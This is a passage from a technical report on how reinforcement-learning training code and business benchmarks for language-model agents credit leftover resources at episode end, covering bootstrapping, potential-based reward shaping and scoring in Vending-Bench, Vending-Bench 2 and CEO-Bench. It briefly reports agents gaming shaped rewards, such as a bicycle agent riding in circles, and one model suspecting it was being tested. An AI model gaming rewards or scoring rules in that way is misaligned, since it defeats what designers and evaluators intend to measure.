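Even when the flags are right, the algorithm may look up the value of the wrong state. Many simulators reset as soon as an episode ends, so the next state they return is the first state of a new episode. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, describe this as the default in their robot simulator. In the shop, the agent would finish with 40 umbrellas and the algorithm would credit it with the value of a newly opened shop. That credit doesn't depend on how much stock is left, so even though the code bootstraps, the agent has no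 more reason to keep stock than if it received no credit at all.

It also matters when the algorithm computes the end value. If it stores a value computed during data collection, that value goes out of date as the estimate improves and the agent's behaviour changes. Sabatini and colleagues instead store the true final state and recompute its value each time they use it. With this fix and three other changes, their algorithm matched or beat the usual one on seven robots with legs. They did not test the fix alone, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from it.

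The opposite mistake is to bootstrap after a true ending. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the most common bug of its kind and warns that it teaches the agent fake continuation values. Suppose the shop closes for good on day 30. The agent never sees what happens next, but its estimate for a closed shop with 40 umbrellas will resemble its estimate for an open shop with the same stock, so the algorithm will count sales that can't take place. In an experiment on resource gathering, this bug would make the agent appear to value stock for its own sake.

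Programmers can catch this error by testing that the target exactly equals the last reward at every termination. They need such tests because, as *rl-triton* points out, these errors tend to produce plausible numbers instead of crashes.

Another remedy avoids the estimate altogether by letting the simulation run past the nominal limit. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, do this when they prepare an agent's first value estimates. If no reward is larger than r_max and the designer will tolerate an error of τ, the number of extra steps needed is

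$$\frac{\ln\left(\tau(1-\gamma)/r_{\max}\right)}{\ln \gamma}$$

rounded up. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted total can't exceed 100, and keeping the error below 1 takes 459 extra steps. For a 30-day shop that would be well over a year of extra trading per episode. The method is therefore expensive, but it measures what the current policy actually does with its leftovers, and no learned guess enters the result. It also requires a simulator that can continue past the limit.

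### Repeated solving for a battery

*Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage* (Jiang and Powell, 2014) describes a way to compute the end value when the same short episode repeats. In the paper, an operator runs a battery in New York that stores up to 6 megawatt-hours and can charge or discharge at 1 megawatt. Each hour the operator submits a price below which the battery will buy and a price above which it will sell. The planning horizon is one day, and the operator uses the same policy every day.

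If stored energy counts for nothing at midnight, the best plan is to sell it all by then, even at a low price. Jiang and Powell suggest first solving the one-day problem with a zero end value, which gives the value of starting a day at each storage level. They then use those values as the end values, solve the day again, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

For example, suppose a battery holds a single unit and one trade is allowed in each period. The price is 40 in the morning, 60 in the evening and 20 late at night.

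| Round | Extra value of ending full | Late-night decision | Value of starting full | Value of starting empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Stay empty | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | Buy at 20 | 100 | 60 |
| 3 | 40 | Buy at 20 | 140 | 100 |

In round 1, the operator sells in the evening and buys nothing afterwards, because energy left in the battery at midnight is assigned no value. The round 1 solution also shows that starting the day with a full battery is worth 40 more than starting with an empty one. In round 2, the operator therefore pays 20 at night for energy worth 40 the next day.

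The policy has now settled, but the values keep rising by 40 per round because each round in effect adds a day to the horizon, and each extra day adds 40 of profit. This is why Jiang and Powell check whether the policies, rather than the values, have converged. The increase is the same for a full battery and an empty one, so it doesn't affect what the operator does.

The paper reports an informal trial in which the policy, as intended, no longer forced storage to zero at the end of the day. It gives no revenue figures for the trial.

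They also suggest moving the end of the horizon to a time when the battery would be empty anyway. In the example, a day that runs from late night to evening would begin with the purchase at 20 and end with the sale at 60. Valuing leftover charge at zero does no harm there, because a sensible operator would have none left. Similarly, if a business has a seasonal clearance, the designer of a simulation of it could end the episode after the clearance instead of on an arbitrary date.

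Repeated solving assumes that tomorrow looks like today. Jiang and Powell trained only on weekdays and say that weekends would need a separate policy. An operator who followed their procedure all week would have to value Friday's leftover energy with Saturday's starting values, because energy may sell for much less on a Saturday than on a working day.

### Learned values at the end of a short lookahead

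A planner can also use learned values at every decision. It looks a few steps ahead, adds the learned value of the state it would reach to the rewards along the way, and picks the action with the highest total. Jiang and Powell's main policy looks ahead only to the hour that the next bid covers. It chooses the pair of bids that maximizes the sum of expected revenue in that hour and the learned value of what follows.

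Jiang and Powell trained the planner on New York prices from 2011 and tested it on weekdays in 2012. It earned $76,513 over the year, 46% more than the $52,444 earned by the best simple rule they tried. That rule bought when prices were unusually low for the hour and sold when they were unusually high. When both learned from the previous month's prices instead of the same month a year earlier, the planner earned $69,247 and the rule $38,312. The planner made money in all twelve months, while the rule lost money in two. Jiang and Powell caution that they had no access to trading firms' secret strategies.

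These figures measure the benefit of learned values within the day. The policy still assigned a value of zero to energy left in the battery at midnight. The battery held 3.75 megawatt-hours or less about 95% of the time, so they concluded that a 4 megawatt-hour battery would have done almost as well at a much lower price, though they add that a weekly horizon might call for more storage. The zero end value may have affected this conclusion, because an operator who empties the battery every night is likely to underestimate how much capacity is worth having.

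More recent agents plan inside a simulation they have learned. *rl-triton* gives the example of DreamerV4, a 2025 system that trains its value estimates on imagined sequences of events. Each sequence has to stop somewhere, so the algorithm uses its current value estimate in place of the events that would have followed. Errors can come from the learned simulation as well as the learned end value, and the planner has no direct way to distinguish them.

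### How learned values go wrong

A learned estimate can be wrong about situations the agent rarely or never met in training. Suppose a shop agent never held more than 40 umbrellas in training and nearly always sold them for 10 each. If it learned to value every umbrella at about 10, it will value 400 umbrellas at about 4,000, although the shop could never find that many customers. Each extra umbrella costs 6 and adds 10 to the estimate, so the agent has a reason to buy as many as it can afford. A salvage value set above cost creates the same error, but here no designer chose the number and it doesn't appear in the environment's rules.

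Further training corrects an overestimate only if some episode passes through the overvalued state and continues long enough for the agent to find that the expected reward doesn't come. If the agent reaches 400 umbrellas only on the last day, the episode always ends too soon for this correction. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend starting training episodes from widely varied states, so some of the shop's episodes should begin with 400 umbrellas on the shelves.

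Reda and colleagues measured a related weakness in policies. They trained walking robots from almost identical starting poses and tested them from more varied ones. In one test with moderately varied poses, a two-legged walker scored 199, while one trained on the same variety scored 1,793. A robot modelled on a cheetah showed no such loss, probably because it settles into similar positions after a fall however it starts. In most of their tests, though, training with more variety slowed learning and lowered the final score. The experiment tested behaviour rather than value estimates, but an estimate trained on the same narrow experience has no better basis for judging unfamiliar states.

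Known facts about the resource can fill some of the gaps. Jiang and Powell's algorithm uses the fact that a fuller battery is never worth less than an emptier one, other things being equal. Whenever it updates the estimate for one state, it raises any lower estimate for a fuller state and reduces any higher estimate for an emptier one. On a test problem with about 150,000 states, the algorithm reached 46% of the best possible revenue after 1,000 rounds of training and 95% after 25,000. Without the adjustment, the same algorithm reached 8% and 76%. The rule suits batteries because an operator can leave energy unused. It would be wrong for umbrellas that cost money to store, since a shop with 400 may well be worse off than one with 40.

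A planner makes random errors worse because it picks the plan with the highest estimate. Suppose two plans are each worth 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The higher estimate will be 12 three times out of four and 8 otherwise, or 11 on average. With ten such plans, the highest estimate averages almost exactly 12. The estimate the planner acts on is therefore too high on average, even though each individual estimate is right on average. The planner is especially likely to choose plans that end with large and unusual holdings, because the estimates for those vary most.

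Jiang and Powell show that the same bias arises when an algorithm averages a limited sample of possible futures and then picks the best bid. In informal tests with 1,000 samples, the bias caused no significant problems. They still changed the method so that it learns the value of a state after the bid but before the prices are known. The algorithm can then draw one set of prices, find the best next bid for it, and average the results over many rounds. Because the averaging now comes after the choice, sampling no longer pushes the values up. Errors in the learned values can still lead to poor bids until training removes them.

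Sabatini and colleagues use another common protection. They train two estimates and take the lower one. If the errors in the example are independent, this lowers the apparent value of the better of two plans from 11 to 9.75, slightly below the truth. With ten plans, the apparent value of the best one is still about 11.8. The protection helps most when the planner has few alternatives, but an agent that can order any quantity of any product has many.

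The estimate also reflects the faults of the policy that produced it. An agent that has never learned to use a tool gets no reward from owning one, so it learns that tools are worthless. It then has no reason to keep them, which leaves it fewer chances to learn their use. Planning several steps ahead can break this cycle if the tool's benefit appears within those steps. If the benefit takes longer, the plan still depends on an end value learned from a policy that leaves the tool unused.

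### Training with a credit that the score omits

Because bootstrapping adds nothing to the evaluation score, it can lead an agent to make purchases that only lower that score. An agent that has learned to value a machine at 27 will pay 10 for one on the last day of a test, and it loses the whole 10 if the test gives no credit for leftovers.

The agent often can't correct for this. The usual target for an open-ended task doesn't depend on the time left, so designers don't need to show the agent a clock, and without one it can't recognise the last day of the test. Even if the test reveals the date, that may not help, because the agent didn't learn in training that the date matters.

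Pardo and colleagues avoided the mismatch by testing their open-ended agents over periods much longer than the training episodes. A shop agent could train in 30-day episodes and then be tested over several years, which would give most of the stock it buys time to sell. The stock left on the final day would be a small part of the total.

An evaluator may also bootstrap. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) addresses test episodes in which a robot runs out of time before finishing its task. Counting these episodes as failures underrates the robot, because it assumes the robot would never have succeeded. The proposed method estimates values from part of the data and uses them to judge how promising the unfinished episodes were. This scores a robot that was about to succeed more fairly, but it also adds the estimate's errors to the score.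 If a business simulation were scored this way, an agent could improve its result by finishing with whatever goods the estimate overvalued.

An experimenter who wants to know why an agent gathers resources therefore needs to check the training code as well as the environment's scoring rule. The rule may give leftovers no value even though the training code credited them in every episode. In that case, a last-day purchase is what we would expect from an agent that learned to prepare for a thirty-first day, so it is not evidence that the agent values the goods for their own sake.

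## When does a bonus for holdings change the task itself?

Besides bootstrapping, which credits leftovers through the training target, a designer can influence what an agent holds by adding rewards during the episode. A shop agent that gets no reward until its first sale may take a long time to discover that it has to buy umbrellas first, so the designer might give it a small reward for each one it buys. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) defines it as training the agent on the task's own rewards plus the extra ones, while still judging its performance on the task's rewards alone.

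Extra rewards can easily draw an agent away from its task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) describes two early cases. A bicycle-riding agent rewarded for moving towards a goal rode in small circles and never arrived, and a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball stood beside it and vibrated. The equivalent in the shop would be buying an umbrella for the bonus, getting rid of it, and buying another.

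In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping that avoids such loops, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and on each step from s to s′ pays the agent

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the potential Φ is 11 times the number of machines the agent owns, and there is no discounting. Buying a machine then adds 11 to the reward and getting rid of it subtracts 11, so a loop that ends with the same number of machines earns no net bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping of this form leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. They also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, can lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the task.

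The penalty for losing potential is essential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross small grids, some containing lava, with a potential based on distance to the goal. They also tried a bonus that rewarded getting closer but didn't penalize moving away, and none of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task. By their calculation, stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells could earn about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

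### The two terms that remain

The proof adds up the shaping rewards over an episode of T steps:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})]$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel (mathematicians call this a telescoping sum), which leaves

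$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The term −Φ(s₀) doesn't affect which policy is best, because the agent can't change its starting state. The agent can influence its final state, so whether the bonus changes the best policy depends on the other term.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains that in an unending task with γ below 1, the final term shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that the potential is bounded. That condition is easy to overlook when the potential counts possessions. A potential of 11 per machine is bounded only if the number of machines is. At γ = 0.99, the final term would not vanish if an agent could expand its stock by slightly more than 1% per step.

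Discounting shrinks the final potential, but the episode ends before it reaches zero. At γ = 0.99, about 4% of it remains after the 324 steps that Khabibullaev and Dandekar allowed, and 74% remains after 30 steps. Without discounting, all of it remains.

The agent's total is then the task's reward plus γᵀΦ(s_T), minus a constant. This is the objective from the start of the report with h = Φ, so shaping that does not set the final potential to zero gives end-of-episode credit. Sorg, Singh and Lewis proved in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (2011) that for every value a planner might add at the end of its lookahead, there is a potential-based reward that ranks the possible outcomes identically, and vice versa. An environment's published score may therefore give no credit for leftover resources while its shaping code credits them in full.

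*PhysEDA* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to chip design, makes the same mistake in arguing that shaping preserves the best policy. Its proof compares runs with the same first and last states, which do have equal shaping totals. But the agent chooses the final layout, and layouts with different potentials receive different totals. The conclusion follows only if every possible final layout has the same potential.

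### Setting the last potential to zero

Forbes and colleagues credit the usual remedy to a 2017 paper by Grześ. The potential keeps its normal value at every step except the last, where it is zero whatever the agent holds:

$$\Phi_n = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the episode ends at step } n \\ \Phi(s_n) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The final term is then always zero, even if episodes end at different times. The same state can have a potential of 11 in the middle of one episode and zero at the end of another. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain the intuition in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Shaping normally subtracts a state's potential on the step after adding it, but there is no next step at the end of an episode.

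The machine costs 10 and yields 3 in each later period. The table shows how much buying one changes the agent's total, with a potential of 11 per machine and no discounting.

| Periods left after purchase | Without shaping | Final potential stands | Final potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | +1 | −10 |
| 1 | −7 | +4 | −7 |
| 3 | −1 | +10 | −1 |
| 4 | +2 | +13 | +2 |

If the final potential is kept, buying a machine at the last step gains 1, just as it did with a salvage value of 11. If the final potential is set to zero, the same purchase loses 10, and a machine again needs at least four periods to earn back its price. With four periods left, the rewards are 1, 3, 3, 3 and −8, because the agent receives a bonus of 11 when it buys the machine and gives back that bonus at the end.

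The final term only has to be independent of the agent's actions, as Bahrpeyma notes, though it is conventionally zero. A constant of 5 would be harmless in episodes of fixed length, but if the agent could end an episode early, discounting would give it a reason to do so.

Recent papers treat time limits differently. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero whenever an episode stops, including at a cut-off after a fixed number of steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set it to zero when the agent reaches the goal or falls into lava, but keep it at the time limit. Which rule is right depends on whether the algorithm bootstraps at the cut-off. Under shaping, the agent's estimate for a state settles at V − Φ, its ordinary value minus its potential, so the bootstrapped target is

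$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\,[V(s') - \Phi(s')] = r + \gamma V(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When the algorithm bootstraps, the potential of the final state cancels. Setting that potential to zero would then subtract it without having added it, and at γ = 0.9 the target would be too low by 9.9 for every machine. If the algorithm does not bootstrap, nothing cancels the final potential, so it has to be zero.

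Setting the final potential to zero removes the incentive to hold things, but it can also distort early learning. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids, potentials are negative and rise to zero at the goal. Lava also ends the episode at a potential of zero, so an agent halfway to the goal gets a shaping reward of about 0.5 for stepping into it, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Falling into lava is never the best policy, because the shaping total is the same for every ending. Early in training, though, agents with the straight-line distance potential died in lava more than twice as often as agents without shaping. A business agent in debt could be drawn to bankruptcy in a similar way. If its potential is its net worth of −100, going bankrupt gives it a shaping reward of 100 on the final step.

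The guarantee applies to the best policy, which a partly trained agent may not have found. Bahrpeyma explains that, for simple tabular learners, shaping has the same effect as raising the initial value estimates by Φ. An agent with a potential of 11 per machine starts out valuing machines highly, and it may buy them late in episodes until it has seen enough episodes end. If a lightly trained agent finishes with surplus machines, an experimenter can't rule out shaping as the cause, even if the final potential was zero.

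The potential can be badly wrong without changing the best policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which uses an image-reading model to improve the potential as training goes on, states that in tasks of finite length the only requirement is that the potential be zero at the end. Bahrpeyma's survey warns that learned potentials are not necessarily zero in final states, so the programmer has to set them to zero there.

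### Paying for net worth step by step

A designer who worries about an agent piling up stock for the final count might instead reward it each day for the change in its net worth. Let W be cash plus stock, with each item valued at a fixed price. Without discounting, the daily rewards add up to

$$(W_1 - W_0) + (W_2 - W_1) + \dots + (W_T - W_{T-1}) = W_T - W_0$$

The total reward is final net worth minus a constant, so the best policy is the same as if the agent received its final net worth as a single reward at the end. Spreading the reward out may make learning easier, but it doesn't change the incentive to hold stock when the episode ends.

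The price at which W values the stock determines when the shop's agent gets paid. Suppose it buys 40 umbrellas at 6 each and sells them at 10:

| Value per umbrella in stock | Reward for buying 40 | Reward per sale | Total if all 40 sell | Total if none sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 160 | 0 |
| 0 | −240 | 10 | 160 | −240 |

If the designer values stock at its selling price, the agent earns its whole profit on the day it buys the umbrellas, and selling them adds nothing. If the designer values stock at what the agent paid for it, the agent has to sell umbrellas to earn anything, but it loses nothing on unsold ones except storage costs. All three rules give the same total when every umbrella sells, and differ only in how they value unsold umbrellas.

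The daily change in net worth is the day's cash flow plus the change in the value of the stock. Using it as the reward is the same as using a cash reward with potential-based shaping, where the potential is the value of the stock. To apply the zero-potential remedy, the designer writes the stock off on the last day. The agent still gets daily feedback, but its total reward is now the change in its cash, so it gains nothing by holding umbrellas at the end.

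If the agent discounts later rewards, the write-off isn't enough. Paying the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) then amounts to an interest-free loan, since the agent gets 11 for a machine now and repays 11 much later, when the repayment counts for less. An idle machine bought for 10 and written off k steps later changes the total by

$$-10 + 11 - 11\gamma^k = 1 - 11\gamma^k$$

At γ = 0.9 this is positive once k reaches 23. An agent with a long enough episode would therefore buy machines it has no work for, even though they have no value when the episode ends.

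The correct form prevents this because it discounts the new potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split it into two parts:

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = [\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)] + (\gamma - 1)\Phi(s')$$

The first part is the plain difference. When the potential is positive, the second is a holding penalty, here 1.1 per machine per step. With that penalty, the discounted shaping rewards for the idle machine add up to zero, so the agent is left with the loss of 10. The designer has to use the same γ as the learning algorithm, which is easy to get wrong if different people write the environment and the training code.

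### Keeping the final potential on purpose

Some researchers deliberately keep the final term because it speeds up learning. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) considers tasks where the only reward comes from reaching a goal. If the last potential is set to zero, every episode from the same start that misses the goal has the same return, so an agent that stopped one step short scores no better than one that wandered off. Keeping the final potential gives the agent that stopped closer a higher score, which is a lasting reason to explore near the goal.

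However, the best policy under the shaped rewards may no longer be the best policy for the task. Cipollone and colleagues address this by training two learners on the same experience. The first learns from the shaped rewards and chooses the actions, while the second learns only from the original rewards and supplies the final policy. They proved that the second learner converges to the best policy for the original task, provided that the algorithm can learn from another policy's actions and that every action always has some chance of being tried. In the machine example, the first learner might keep buying at the last step because it gains 1 under the shaped rewards, while the second would learn from the same purchases that buying then loses 10 under the original rewards. An experimenter who wants to study accumulation with such a system should test the second learner.

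Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) say in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that running two learners doubles the computation, and they argue that one is often enough. They proved that in goal-reaching tasks a non-zero final potential doesn't change the ranking of policies that reach the goal within the time limit. In a test with eight connected rooms, their single learner did better than the two-learner method.

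This defence is convincing for goal-reaching tasks, but it does not carry over to a shop or a workshop. A robot that reaches its goal has finished, whereas a business can end with any amount of stock, and the designer's potential would rank those endings. For tasks in general, Canonaco and colleagues give a length of episode beyond which the final potential no longer changes the best policy:

$$H > \log_\gamma \frac{\Delta}{\Phi_{\max} + R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)}$$

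Here Δ is the difference in expected return between the best policy and the second best, Φ_max is the largest potential, and R_max is the largest reward per step. With γ = 0.99, Φ_max = 100, R_max = 1 and Δ = 1, the episode needs at least 528 steps. If Δ is 0.1, it needs at least 757. Many business simulations are much shorter than that. The result also compares the shaped episode with the unending version of the task, so it guarantees nothing for a task that really ends at step T.

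### Credit for use and credit for holding

A bonus that survives to the end can help an agent. In the short paper *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (2013), Eck, Soh and colleagues used one in a planner that could look only a few steps ahead. The agent explores a grid of rocks of unknown quality. It earns 10 for sampling a good rock or leaving the grid, and loses 10 for sampling a bad rock. Without the bonus, the planner's short lookahead led it to take the certain 10 for leaving whenever it could. With a potential that favoured learning about the rocks before leaving, the agent sampled more of them and earned much more of the original reward.

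That potential counted at the end of each plan, but the episode continued afterward. The agent could then use what it had learned to find good rocks, and the researchers measured success by the rewards from those rocks and from leaving. The bonus stood in for rewards that came after the plan ended.

The same reasoning can justify a final potential when an episode is truncated and the algorithm doesn't bootstrap, as long as Φ equals the continuation value.

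The potential of 11 per machine does not depend on whether the machine is useful. The agent receives 11 for a third machine even if the workshop has work for only two, and it would still receive 11 for each of the three if the workshop lost its last customer and closed.

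## How do business simulations for language-model agents count what is left?

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn the value of leftover resources from its rewards, even if nobody explains the rule. A language-model agent in a business benchmark has usually been trained already. It reads a description of the task, runs a simulated company through software tools, and gets a score after the run ends. Credit for leftover resources can therefore affect its decisions only if it knows about the credit, from its instructions or elsewhere.

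### Stock at purchase price

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a language-model agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders by email, and the goods reach its storeroom a few days later. To stock the machine, set prices or collect the cash, it has to instruct a second agent, which stands in for a human worker. Sales depend on price, day of the week, season, weather and the range of products.

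The main score is net worth at the end, the sum of cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold products at their wholesale price. The salvage value of unsold products therefore equals their cost, so in the newsvendor model the agent has no reason to limit its orders to what it expects to sell.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had the highest average net worth, at $2,217.93 over five runs. A person who played the same game for five hours reached $844.05. But very little of Sonnet's net worth was cash. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and the runner-up, OpenAI's o3-mini, ended with more than its starting $500 in cash, and it was not the run with the highest net worth.

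By a rough estimate from the published figures, at least 85% of that best run's net worth was unsold products and money left in the machine. Two of Sonnet's five runs failed to increase their net worth, so together they contributed at most $1,000 to the five-run total of $11,090. The other three therefore averaged at least $3,363, and the best of them reached at least that. No more than $500 of its net worth was cash, so the run would have scored $500 or less if only cash had counted.

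Judging from the logs, the model probably wasn't deliberately exploiting the stock credit. Backlund and Petersson found that when the machine ran low, the model ordered new products instead of restocking from its storeroom, and they attributed this to mismanagement. The scoring rule didn't penalise the mistake, so a run in which the stored stock kept growing got the highest score.

The agents also had no fixed end date to plan for. A run stopped after 2,000 messages. Each tool took between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, so the number of days depended on which tools the model chose. The longest run, by o3-mini, lasted 222 simulated days.

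### A year, and only the bank balance

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 and the daily fee, but a run now lasts one simulated year unless the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. In the instructions, Andon Labs tells the agent that its score depends only on its bank balance at the end of the year, and that unrealised profits don't count. Clearer scoring was one aim of the new version.

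The instructions make the one-year limit a deadline within the task. It would otherwise look like a truncation, because a vending machine could keep trading after a year. An agent that lets its stock run out in December is therefore doing what Andon Labs asked, even though this would look odd in a real business.

Suppose the agent buys 100 cans at $1 each and they arrive on the last day, too late to sell. Under the first rule, cash falls by $100 and stock rises by $100, so the score doesn't change. Under the second rule, the score falls by $100. (If the cans are still on their way when the run stops, they lower the first score by $100 too, because it counts only products in storage or in the machine.)

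The two rules also lead to different order sizes when an order arrives with time left to sell some of it. Suppose a can costs $1 and sells for $2, and demand until the end is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200 cans. If leftovers are valued at zero, the newsvendor ratio is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0), or one half, so the agent should order 100 cans and will have 25 left on average. If leftovers are valued at $1 each, the agent should order 200 and will have 100 left on average. The average cash profit is $50 for the smaller order and zero for the larger one.

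The scoring rule should also affect the agent's prices near the end. If only money counts, the agent should ignore what it paid for its cans and charge whatever brings in the most cash before the deadline. If unsold cans count at $1 each, selling one for 90 cents lowers the score.

An agent has to start turning leftover stock and uncollected payments into money in its account before the last afternoon. It has to move cans from the storeroom to the machine and sell them there. Card payments take up to a day to reach the account, and the agent has to collect coins from the machine, or they presumably won't be counted. A model that prepared for all this would stop buying stock while it kept selling, so its balance should rise faster in the last weeks of the year than before. Andon Labs plots average balances over the year, but when it explains what the best models have in common, it cites steady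 tool use throughout and good purchase prices. Those habits help all year, so they don't show how a model handles the end of it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at $11,181.87 and Claude Opus 4.7 at $10,936.76. On 24 September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added six-run averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The research group Epoch AI, which republishes the scores, quotes an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, about four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

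According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, ordered in quantities too small for the wholesale discounts, and suspected throughout that it was taking an exam. It correctly recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. Such a model might also recall that unsold stock counts at its wholesale price, which stopped being true in the second version. Its small orders don't suggest that Fable 5.2 acted on the old rule, but the possibility is a good reason to state the current rule in the instructions.

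### A software company with 500 days to live

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives the agent 500 days to run a subscription-software company that starts with $1 million in cash and no customers. The agent writes Python programs to set prices, buy advertising, fund development and support, and bargain with business clients. The agent's score is the cash on hand at the end of the run, which stops early if cash falls below zero.

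This company has no stock, but its other assets, including subscribers, reputation, product improvements and unfinished research, count for nothing when the episode ends. Subscribers pay every 30 days, so one who pays on day 480 won't pay again before the end, although the company still pays for the computing they use. To get the highest score, an agent should first stop investing and then spend less and less on keeping customers happy. A real owner who did this would ruin a business that they might have been able to sell.

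Claude Fable 5 appears to have planned for something like it. On day 469 of its best run, it wrote a program to forecast its cash for the remaining weeks. In that forecast, operations spending is $35,000 in the first week, then $28,000, $28,000, $14,000 and $7,000. Day 500 falls in the middle of the last week, which may explain part of the final drop. It doesn't explain the halving the week before, and neither do the expected cancellations, since under the program's central assumption about four-fifths of the company's 7,061 customers would still be there at the end.

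That is a plan, not a record of what the agent spent. Chen and colleagues present it as an example of sophisticated forecasting and don't discuss the deadline. The amounts at stake were also small by then. The company had $12.59 million on day 469 and finished with $12.63 million.

Other models gave up their customers much earlier. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol gradually wound down to zero customers by day 420 and still finished with $11.3 million, second to Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 lost its last customers around the middle of the run and came third with $2.4 million. A buyer would pay very little for either company beyond the cash in its account, but the benchmark measures only final cash.

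The deadline can't fully explain these exits. A subscriber on day 420 could have paid two or three more bills, so an agent winding down only because the end was near would have waited. Competitors in the simulation keep raising what customers expect, so keeping subscribers may have become too expensive.

A program with fixed rules and no language model finished with $15.76 million in cash, more than any language model, without preparing for the end. As long as its cash stayed above a floor, it spent $6,950 a day on development and advertising, up to day 500. Stopping this spending a month early would have saved at most $208,500, or 1.3% of its final cash. An agent can therefore score very well in a run this long without taking the ending into account.

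Chen and colleagues also tried a 50-day version in which they told agents to maximise cash over the shorter period, and every model they tested finished with less than it had started with. They take this as a sign that most models are weak at steering towards a short-term goal. The balance alone wouldn't establish that, because a company that is investing in growth can also run down its cash. In its best full-length run, Fable 5 was down to roughly $626,000 on day 30 but finished with $12.6 million. The 50-day losses look like errors because the agents had been told to maximise cash within 50 days, so they had no reason to pay for growth that would arrive on day 100.

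In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit with real money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three models launched five businesses each on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 apiece, and that all fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business, so an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. A new business can't earn back most of its spending within three days, so ranking by profit over that period favours the agent that spends least.

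### Between full credit and none

The profit formula that Wodecki and colleagues use for their simulated factory lies between these extremes:

$$\pi = C_h - C_0 + R_h + V_h$$

C₀ and C_h are the starting and final cash, R_h is the face value of what customers still owe, and V_h is the salvage value of the stock in the warehouse.

The formula's term for customers' unpaid bills matters when a sale happens near the end of a run. In one example, the factory runs for five periods, and a customer buys four monitors for 200 and pays one period after shipment. If the factory ships in period 4, the money arrives in time and profit is 172. If it assembles the monitors a period later, it ships in period 5, pays a late penalty of 8 and is still owed the 200 when the run ends. Profit under the formula falls by only 8, whereas final cash would fall by at least 200 because it leaves out the unpaid bill.

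Goods still in transit from a supplier get no credit. In the small test factory, a chip costs 0.5, arrives one period after the order and has a salvage value of 0.1. Ordering an unneeded chip therefore loses 0.4 in the second-to-last period and the full 0.5 in the last. The formula never subtracts the value of starting stock, so the agent gets full credit for whatever remains of it. The factory starts with chips, boards and monitors with a total salvage value of 13.6, and an agent that left them untouched would receive all 13.6 at the end, though storage charges and penalties for missed sales would far outweigh it.

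The table compares the four rules. The middle columns show how the score changes if the agent spends 100 on stock it can no longer use or sell. The last row uses the factory's chips as the example.

| Benchmark | What counts at the end | Stock has arrived | Stock is still in transit | Money owed or not yet collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Cash, money in the machine, stock at purchase price | 0 | −100 | Money in the machine counts |
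| Vending-Bench 2 | Bank balance | −100 | −100 | Does not count |
| CEO-Bench | Cash | No stock to buy | No stock to buy | Does not count |
| Factory-simulator | Change in cash, unpaid customer bills, warehouse stock at salvage value | −80 | −100 | Unpaid bills count |

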